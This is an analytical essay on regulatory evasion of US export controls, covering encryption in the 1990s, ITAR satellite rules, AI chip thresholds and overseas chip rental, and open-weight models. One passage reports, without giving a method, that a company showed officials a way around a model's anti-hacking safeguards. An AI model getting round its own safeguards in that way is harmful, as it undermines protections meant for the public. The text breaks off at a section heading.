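Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 56-bit key therefore has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

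American companies could sell encryption of any strength at home, but the government restricted exports because strong encryption would make it harder for its intelligence agencies to read foreign messages. Until late 1996, the US Munitions List, which mostly covers weapons, included encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Commerce Department then took over the controls. It allowed companies to export encryption with keys of up to 56 bits if they submitted a plan to develop products with key recovery, a built-in way to obtain the key without the user's help.

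The easiest response to export controls on encryption was to sell foreigners a weaker product. Financial Cryptography (2008) quotes the founder of C2Net, a maker of web server software, as saying that most companies did this. C2Net instead set up a team of developers abroad to write its software. This is a fairly clear case of migration, since the founder gave the rule as the reason. The founder's claim about competitors is less reliable because it was made in defense of C2Net's choice.

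### The same code on paper and on disk

In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether the textbook *Applied Cryptography* could be exported, and officials said it could. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the source code printed in the book, and they said the disk needed a licence. Finney (1996), a programmer who had worked on encryption software, pointed out on a mailing list that this distinction would make little sense if a scanner could reliably turn printed pages back into a file.

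The Commerce Department kept the distinction anyway. Its December 1996 rule, as quoted in a post on the Linux kernel mailing list, stated that a printed book of encryption source code "is not itself subject to" the export regulations.

The company behind PGP, an email encryption program, took advantage of this. In *The History of Code is Free Speech*, Gene Hoffman (2020) recalls working out a plan in 1997 with two of the company's lawyers to publish the program's complete source code as a book, in a typeface designed for scanners. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, activists took the 12 volumes, with 6,000 pages of code, to Norway and scanned them. The activists said the company had no part in the scanning, but its choice of typeface had made their work much easier.

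Gene Hoffman's account is good evidence that the exemption caused the company to print the code. The exemption probably did less to spread PGP abroad. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* notes that the code had already appeared on a Dutch website, with no claim that it had been exported legally, before the scanned version went up at the University of Oslo. The books mainly gave foreigners a copy they could more plausibly call legal, which presumably mattered most to businesses.

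Printing PGP's code meant giving up little, because its developer already released the code for each version so that others could check it for weaknesses. A company that kept its code secret would have had to reveal it to use the same exemption. Publishing an AI model's weights similarly means giving up their secrecy.

Several people challenged the distinction between paper and disk in court, arguing that source code is speech and that the First Amendment therefore protects it:

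- **Karn** lost in a federal district court in 1996. The judge reasoned that the government was controlling what the code on the disk could do, not the ideas it expressed.
- **Daniel Bernstein**, who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, won. In May 1999 an appeals court panel held that making him get a licence first was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before they did.
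- **Peter Junger**, a law professor, had learned from the Commerce Department that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000 another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules.

The cases established that source code can count as speech, but no appeals court ruling against the export controls remained in force, so the cases did not settle how far the government may restrict the export of code.

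### Counting foreign encryption products

The main evidence that the controls had failed to keep encryption out of foreign hands was a George Washington University survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). It updated an earlier survey using mailing-list requests, trade publications and web searches, and found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104, then Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel.

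At least 167 of the products used strong encryption, which Hoffman and colleagues defined as any of five methods that allow keys longer than 56 bits. They judged that foreign products were on average as good as American ones. Foreign buyers could therefore get strong encryption without an American supplier.

It is much less clear that the controls caused the growth. The survey counted products, not sales, so a free program with a few users counted as much as a bestseller. Some of the increase came from better searching. For example, Mexico's total rose from one to six because the researchers discovered five products from a company founded in 1996. They did not systematically update the American total, which was 963 in 1997, so the survey can't show whether foreign products were increasing faster than American ones. Growing internet use would have increased both.

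Americans for Computer Privacy, a group campaigning against the controls, paid for part of the study by Hoffman and colleagues. Two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which had bought the company that made PGP. The paper summarises an earlier government study, from 1996, which found that American software still dominated world markets and that customers sometimes chose foreign products because they couldn't tell how strong the encryption was.

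Company histories are better evidence of what the controls caused. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so American companies had lost sales of other software too because of the controls. Baltimore Technologies, with headquarters in London, sold a program that added strong encryption to the export versions of American browsers, which had only weak encryption.

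But other foreign companies succeeded in markets where the controls gave them no advantage. In early 1999, Check Point, an Israeli maker of network security software, earned 45% of its revenue in the United States, where its American competitors could sell encryption of any strength.

### What the weak versions left behind

The government gave up most of the controls in January 2000. Companies could now export strong encryption to most private customers after a single review, and anyone could publish source code online if they notified the government. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials still reviewed products in advance, required reports after export, and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

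Many web servers and browsers still supported weak "export-grade" encryption fifteen years after the end of the rule that had made it attractive, because programmers had left it in for compatibility with old software. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone intercepting a connection could make both ends use this weak encryption. The attacks exploited 512-bit public keys, which computers use to set up a connection and which are much weaker than their length suggests. By 2015 an attacker could break some of them within hours using rented computers.

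The exemption for weak encryption therefore gave companies a reason to build less secure products, a harm separate from any effect on foreign competition. It also exposed users inside the United States, who had always been allowed strong encryption. The website of the National Security Agency, which had wanted foreigners to use weak encryption, was vulnerable to FREAK.

### Satellites without American parts

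Satellite makers couldn't change the form of their product as easily, but they could change where its parts came from. The United States had long controlled commercial satellites as munitions, and in 1996 it moved communications satellites to the Commerce Department's lighter rules. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes reviewed the accident with the Chinese, and the Pentagon concluded that the engineers had very likely helped China find the fault. Rockets and ballistic missiles have a lot in common, so Congress put satellites and their parts back on the munitions list from March 1999.

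These controls, part of the regulations known as ITAR, also apply to American parts inside foreign satellites. A European company that used even one American part needed American permission to launch from China. According to Connectivity Business News, every foreign commercial satellite contained American parts at the time, so the law effectively kept all of these satellites off Chinese rockets.

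The French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002. Its customers could use Chinese rockets. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* estimates that these were as much as 40% cheaper than Western ones. The first of the satellites launched on a Chinese rocket in April 2005.

American officials doubted that the satellites were free of controlled parts. Export Law Blog's *U.S. Threatens Thales Alenia Space over “ITAR-Free” Satellite* describes how Thales resisted their investigation by using a French law that restricts giving information to foreign authorities. In August 2013, SpaceNews reported, the company conceded that the satellites had contained controlled American parts. It said its American suppliers had been misclassifying the parts since about 2000, and the State Department accepted that the suppliers were responsible for any violations.

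The best-known example of migration to an exempt product was therefore partly a case of mislabelling. European companies could assemble a competitive satellite, and they did win orders from customers whose satellites were launched by China, but they still depended on the United States for some parts.

### Did the rules cost America its market share?

The usual account, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market* gives it, is that the law encouraged foreign rivals to take business from American manufacturers. The figures most often cited come from a government study, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which measured the American share in several ways:

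| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Those in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, are probably the fairest comparison, because large fleets of small American satellites in lower orbits inflated the total for the 1990s. The American share of geostationary satellites fell by 10 percentage points, about half as much as the American share of revenue.

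The timing also casts doubt on the usual account that the law caused the losses. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, points out that a satellite often takes at least three years to get from order to launch, and that the statistics record its revenue in the year of launch. Customers must therefore have ordered most of the satellites launched from 1999 to 2001 before the law took effect. Yet by the end of 2001, American companies had already lost 11 of the 21 points by which their revenue share fell, and 6 of the 10 points in geostationary orbit. Licensing delays might have held up a few launches, but the law can't have made American companies lose orders that customers had already placed.

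Hoffner offers several other explanations. The telecoms crash after 2000 helped bankrupt the satellite operator Globalstar, which had bought many American satellites. Another American company, Teledesic, cancelled its plans for a large fleet. Europe and China were building up their space industries anyway, for security and jobs. The American share of revenue had also nearly recovered by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while the strict controls still applied.

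That recovery doesn't necessarily mean that foreign customers returned, because the revenue figures include government satellites. A few expensive American military launches could raise the share in any year. Hoffner also accepts that the share might have been even higher under lighter rules.

The effect of subsidies is harder to separate from that of the controls. The Air Force Research Laboratory noted that European governments invested directly in commercial satellite making, and that European manufacturers introduced three new satellite models in five years while American ones introduced none. But some American companies claimed that the European Space Agency was paying for new components to avoid ITAR. In one reported case, the manufacturer of a star tracker, which works out a satellite's orientation from the stars, replaced its American parts with French ones. If the claim is right,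 some of the subsidies were themselves a response to the controls.

### What the industry surveys could establish

The 2007 study relied mainly on a compulsory survey of American space companies, 202 of which replied. They blamed ITAR for $2.35 billion in lost sales from 2003 to 2006, only about 1% of their total revenue but roughly 17% of their foreign sales. Officials refused only about 1% of licence applications, so most of the reported losses came from delay. The average wait for permission to hold technical discussions with foreigners doubled from 52 to 106 days. Compliance cost the largest contractors about 1% of their foreign sales and companies at the bottom of the supply chain nearly 8%.

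The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) reported a later, much larger survey. Of its 3,780 respondents, 336 said they had avoided exporting products covered by ITAR and 128 said export controls had helped create foreign competitors. Only 19 had moved production or research abroad. If business did leave the United States, it mostly went to foreign companies that expanded, as in the two-firm model.

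Both surveys are good evidence of delays and costs, which companies could find in their own records. They are weaker evidence of lost sales, because a company rarely knows why a customer bought elsewhere. All the respondents were in the United States, and the surveys did not ask foreign buyers what they would have done without the controls. Respondents also had an interest in lighter controls. The 2014 survey asked companies to choose from a list of eight harmful effects. Of the companies that said they had avoided exports under the Commerce Department's rules, 27 mentioned ITAR in their explanations.

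### The reform of 2014

The government concluded that the controls were doing little good without settling the argument about market share. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) found that foreign companies already sold equivalents of many ordinary communications satellites and parts, so strict controls on these would not stop a hostile country from buying them. The controls would also leave American officials knowing less about what that country was building, because it would stop buying American components. The departments still wanted some controls, since even an ordinary satellite could provide basic military communications to a country with little experience in space.

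Congress let the president change the rules, and the Department of State (2014) revised the munitions list, effective that November. Most commercial communications satellites and their parts moved back to Commerce Department control, and exporters could send many of them to close allies without an individual licence. A satellite or part that also had civilian uses stayed on the munitions list only if it gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and was available almost exclusively there. Foreign companies' ability to make a substitute matters just as much for controls on AI chips.

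The reform kept the ban on sending American satellites or parts to China, so a satellite operator that wanted a cheap Chinese launch still had a reason to look for a satellite without American parts.

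## Export controls on AI chips: exempt products, places and firms

In 2022, no foreign manufacturer could offer Chinese AI developers a full substitute for Nvidia's best chips, whereas foreign satellite makers had learned to use fewer American parts. The developers could more easily find American chips that the export rules exempted because of their design, location or owner. US officials have spent four years closing these gaps but have reopened a few.

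Chip controls differ in purpose from most rules on AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to deny computing power to developers in China, and its chip rules don't require those developers to test a model before releasing it. A developer that turns to exempt chips is therefore making up for a shortage of computing power rather than avoiding a safety check. The most important measure is how much of the lost computing power it recovers. If a control takes away 100 units and the developer regains 60 through exempt channels, it is still 40 short.

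### Chips built just below the line

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence for sending the most powerful AI chips to China, and it presumed that it would refuse most applications. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the requirement applied to chips that met both of these conditions:

1. The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.
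2. The number of operations it could do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, came to 4,800 or more.

A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800. BIS now calls this score total processing performance (TPP).

A chip was controlled only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could make one exempt by slowing its connections without changing its processing speed. It turned the A100 into the A800 this way, and the H100 into the H800. The scores below are calculated from Nvidia's published specifications.

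| Chip | TPP | Connection speed | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Exempt | Covered |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | Exempt | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Exempt | Exempt until April 2025 |

Customers don't want slower connections, so the rule almost certainly caused Nvidia to design the A800 and H800. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some exempt chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The revised rule dropped the connection-speed test and, from November 2023, covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

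The revision also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, buyers could have linked several small chips to match one large one. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Exporters could send a second tier of somewhat weaker data-centre chips to China if they notified BIS first and officials didn't object within 25 days. A data-centre chip stayed out of both tiers if it had a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 2,400 and a density below 3.2, or a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density below 1.6.

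Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It has only 15% of the H100's processing performance, so it is a poor chip for training. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model. The new limits therefore restricted training models much more than running them.

BIS set a looser threshold for gaming chips, exempting chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card scored about 5,300, and before the end of 2023 the company announced a Chinese version that scored about 4,700. Two products came in just below two new thresholds within months, so there is little need for a statistical test to call this bunching.

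### The chips behind DeepSeek-V3

The best-documented use of an exempt chip is the training of DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s and used 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if every chip ran continuously. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training would have cost about $5.6 million.

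This figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, which also need chips. SemiAnalysis, an independent research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s. DeepSeek needed only 2,048 chips for its final run, but it could easily have used many more to prepare for it.

The H800 had been under export controls for more than a year when V3 came out, but such controls don't remove chips that customers already have. When companies asked BIS for longer notice of new controls, it replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

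DeepSeek's engineers also worked around the H800's slow connections by scheduling the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating, and by setting aside part of each chip to handle the traffic. The first control therefore made DeepSeek use some extra engineering effort and give up some processing capacity. It can't have hindered the company much more than that, because Nvidia had left the H800's processing speed intact.

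### Licences in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, because of the chip's fast memory and connections. By August officials had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has about 6.7 times the H20's TPP, to approved customers in China. These chips have to pass through the United States for testing and would presumably incur a 25% import tariff there, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

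The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, an example given in the rule, has a TPP of about 20,900. This time officials seem to have set the limits to fit existing chips. They also made it hard to design new chips to fit under the limits, since only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out can qualify.

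The chips still need a licence, so this is a softer rule and not an exemption. An exporter must show that American customers won't wait longer for their orders. It can send China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to US customers. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China and several other countries.

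BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese developer may therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore, although American officials could more easily inspect the one in Singapore.

### Renting chips abroad

An export licence governs where a chip goes. Logging in from Beijing to a server in Malaysia doesn't move the chip, so a Chinese company could rent chips that it wasn't allowed to buy. BIS knew this by October 2023, when it cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It dealt with the subsidiaries by requiring a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. It asked for public comments on renting.

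An abandoned regulation then made the rule on subsidiaries less clear. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework. A year later, officials were examining whether companies had used a loophole to ship chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

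BIS responded on 31 May 2026 with guidance that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies dated from 2023 and had never lapsed (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). But it let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using the chips they had, and Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance didn't define "bona fide".

Few rental arrangements are public. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to coverage of one in Johor, Malaysia, where the company Speedmatrix reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing these chips,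 which would plainly breach the controls. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusations (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

Some of this renting would happen without export controls, because a Chinese company may want servers near its customers in South-East Asia. Training abroad is better evidence of migration, because a developer can train a model almost anywhere and would usually prefer chips close to its engineers.

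The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls to the renting of AI chips in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The House of Representatives had already voted 369–22 for a bill with the same purpose, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

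The rule still regulates the chips, not the rental contract. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

- **Threshold.** Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- **Later changes.** The rule also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips arrive.
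- **Existing customers.** Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027.
- **New countries.** Advanced chips now need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying customers with American headquarters.

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP per chip, would be 2.7 times the threshold. The company could still have trained V3 on 760 of them, but training would have taken about five months instead of two. A developer could therefore train smaller models or run finished ones without exceeding the threshold. A frontier developer in late 2026 would need far more than 760 of these chips in one place.

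The threshold also gives operators a reason to divide their computing power. Morrison Foerster advises those with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. If that leads to many unconnected data centres that each offer Chinese customers slightly less than 12 million TPP, it would be the usual bunching just below a threshold. A developer could use these data centres for separate experiments, but not easily for one large training run.

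Another exception covers a "commercial recommender", presumably software that chooses which videos or products to show people. The same chips can train a recommender or a chatbot, so companies could be tempted to label chatbot work as recommender work.

Data centres in Asia have begun to sound out American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to a headline in The Business Times. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. A loss of Chinese demand could explain the fall, but the October price dates from two weeks before the announcement, and investors were losing confidence in AI in the same weeks, so the price might have fallen anyway.

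### Exemptions for particular firms

Some foreign chipmakers with factories in China have had exemptions as "validated end-users". BIS checks these companies in advance, and exporters can then send them specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. Samsung and SK hynix, two South Korean makers of memory chips, had this status for their Chinese factories, but it has expired. Introl reports that they now receive licences for a year at a time.

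The October 2022 rule had also favoured foreign owners. It set a presumption of denial for licences to ship chipmaking equipment to advanced Chinese-owned factories, but allowed case-by-case review for factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries.

These exemptions have probably caused little migration. The Korean companies built their Chinese factories years before the controls, and a Chinese chipmaker can't get Samsung's status by changing its product or moving its servers. The exemptions might still help Chinese chipmaking if skills or equipment spread from the factories to local companies. But if the exemptions were withdrawn, the factories could lose customers to Chinese rivals.

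A validated end-user also accepts more oversight in return for its exemption. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, BIS opened the programme to data centres in some countries and required high standards of physical security and cybersecurity. An operator that joins the programme would be supervised more closely than one that buys chips in a country where no licence is needed.

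BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods, often including goods that others can buy freely. Because the restrictions applied only to the companies named, a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS closed that gap with the affiliates rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones.

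The United States suspended the affiliates rule after six weeks, and in exchange China suspended its own new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The US suspension was to run from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. The rule was in force too briefly to show whether listed companies would have cut their stakes to 49%, the obvious way around it. The suspension mattered less for AI chips, because the separate test of headquarters and ultimate parent already covered Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

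### How much computing power got through

Exempt places make it easier to smuggle chips. Until November 2026, an exporter could usually send advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, and a buyer there could secretly send them on. BIS said it added the five countries because of the risk of such diversion.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The low figure would fill almost five clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3, and the median would fill 68. The range is wide because researchers have to work largely from reported cases. The press tends to report large deals and those that went wrong, and nobody knows what share of the total these represent.

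Private contracts make rented computing power harder to estimate than it should be, given that the chips sit in known buildings and the operators bill their customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS didn't quantify the computing involved when it announced the new rule. Officials should learn much more from the licence applications due by February, at least about operators that apply.

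Without these figures nobody can calculate a leakage rate for the chip controls. The fall in covered activity is also unknown, because it depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the rules.

### Did the gaps cancel out the controls?

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier, so if the controls were meant to keep China years behind, they have failed so far. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems in July, although the company had comparatively little computing power.

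The controls may still have had an effect. Without them, the seven-month lag might have been three months, or nothing, but we can't observe how China would have done without export controls. Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment, says the evidence suggests the controls have widened the gap in computing power between the United States and China. They may well have contributed, but American companies were also spending enormous sums on data centres, which would have widened the gap too.

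The best evidence that the gaps matter comes from Moonshot. The company rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power, The Business Times reports, citing people familiar with the company.

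If the forecast is right, renting chips abroad had offset much of the controls' effect on Moonshot, and the controls would slow the company considerably once it could no longer rent them. Both common readings of the chip controls would then be partly true, because exempt channels kept Chinese development going and the controls can still slow it.

The forecast is for a complete loss of access, but the new rule allows some renting below the threshold and more under licence. The forecast also comes from anonymous sources, and a company hoping for lighter rules or more state support has reason to sound worried. Doubling the time between releases would not necessarily double Moonshot's lag behind the frontier. When a company goes from releasing a model every six months to releasing one a year, the average age of its newest model rises from three months to six. The average lag would therefore grow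 by only three months if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. It would grow by more if Moonshot also had to train weaker models.

A delay at Z.AI, another Chinese developer, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of chips. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 and missed the date. The new rule had only just taken effect and gave existing customers 90 days' grace, so it is unlikely to be the main cause. One of the sources in The Business Times partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, the training of a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic had been making distillation harder for Chinese companies. The same source said the chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

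Kratsios also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, in its case from Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, Kimi K3's performance is weaker evidence of how well a developer can manage with few chips, because it depends partly on the computing Anthropic did in American data centres to train Fable.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. That is only slightly longer than Epoch's average, and the two obstacles arrived together, so a somewhat larger gap in 2027 would not show which one caused it. Comparing Chinese developers might help identify the cause. If those that relied on foreign data centres fall further behind than those that trained mainly in China, the chip rule is the more likely cause, since distillation safeguards should affect both groups.

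### What each channel lets the United States see and stop

The gaps also differ in how much control they leave with American officials.

| Source of computing power | What US officials can find out | Whether they can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt chips sold to China | The seller's records | Future sales only |
| H200s sold to China under licence | The buyer, its security measures and listed remote users | Future sales, and perhaps repairs |
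| Chips rented abroad | The operator's customer records, if it cooperates | Yes, through pressure on the operator |
| Smuggled chips | Very little | Only by catching shipments |
| Chinese-made chips | Very little | Only indirectly, through controls on chipmaking equipment |

Rented access is the easiest of these to reverse. DeepSeek could keep its H800s after BIS changed the rules, but a company that rents loses access when the operator closes its account. A rented chip abroad is also easier to monitor than one in China, although few operators had to report anything to BIS before November 2026.

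Closing the rental gap would probably push some Chinese AI development to smuggled chips and some to processors from Chinese companies such as Huawei. American officials could then know less about that development, even if it slowed. Such a shift could be enough to make matters worse under a safety rule, but a rule meant to deny computing power fails only if the replacement chips come close to making up for what the developers lost. That depends mostly on how many good chips China can make.

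## Open-weight models: exempt from export control and from federal testing

Chip controls limit what a foreign developer can train, but anyone can download an open-weight model. In 2026 the US government twice tried to gain some control over finished American models, through an export order against Anthropic in June and a voluntary testing programme in August. The legal basis for the order would not have applied to published weights, and the White House left open models out of the programme. Critics conclude that these exemptions now give developers a reason to publish their weights.

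### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a company, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had found only a few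 minor software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

Commerce eased the order two weeks later. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a second letter that let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Commerce had withdrawn the rest of the order by early August.

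The legal theory had three steps:

1. BIS can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction.
2. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.
3. Letting somebody use a model over the internet counts as releasing the model.

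The doubtful step is treating use of a model as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House's bill on remote access also suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked the power to control such access.

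Commerce could reply that access to a model does transfer its technology, because users can copy much of the model's ability through distillation. But the export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation should not count for more than the possibility of reconstructing source code.

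The order also went further than one of the rules it cited, covering every foreigner in the world rather than just military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The withdrawal may mean that no court ever rules on whether it did.

### Why the order couldn't have reached published weights

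Model weights fit export law much better than remote access does, because they are the technology itself and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit". Once a developer publishes them, however, the published-information exclusion removes them from the export regulations, and an "is informed" letter can only cover items subject to those regulations.

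The exclusion seems to protect publishing as well as the copies that circulate afterwards. Under official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a scientist needed no licence to send a paper on controlled technology to a foreign journal, because the regulations did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". By the same reasoning, a developer wouldn't need a licence to upload its weights to a public website. PGP's publishers relied on the same exclusion when they printed their code.

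The Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion might even have helped Anthropic, because so many people used its models. That seems doubtful, because the millions of people who could put questions to Fable could not obtain the model itself.

A developer could lose the exclusion from export control if its licence forbids users to pass the weights on. Commerce could also rewrite the rule for AI models, as it did for some encryption software and for files for making guns. Changing the rule before a model's release might work if the change survived a free-speech challenge, but changing it afterwards would not remove the copies already in circulation.

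The Biden administration had deliberately left published weights uncontrolled. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first export control written for model weights. The control covered models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, counting any fine-tuning. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that it did not apply to published weights or to some closed models built from published ones. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised that the rule would not inhibit the publication of weights "in any way".

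BIS judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. In 2024, NTIA, a federal telecommunications agency, had found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Politics may also have mattered, since Just Security links the exclusion to the backlash against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The Trump administration then abandoned the Diffusion Rule, so by June 2026 no rule in force dealt specifically with weights.

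| US measure | Use of a closed model over the internet | A closed model's weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Exempt | Covered from 10^26 FLOP | Exempt |
| Order against Anthropic, June 2026 | Covered for foreigners | Covered | Would have been exempt |
| Testing framework, August 2026 | Voluntary test before release | Voluntary test before release | Exempt at first |

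The Anthropic order therefore widened the difference between closed and open models. Under the Diffusion Rule, export control posed little risk to a company that kept its weights on its own servers. But in June 2026 Anthropic lost the use of two products because they were on its own servers and it could switch them off.

### What the testing programme covers

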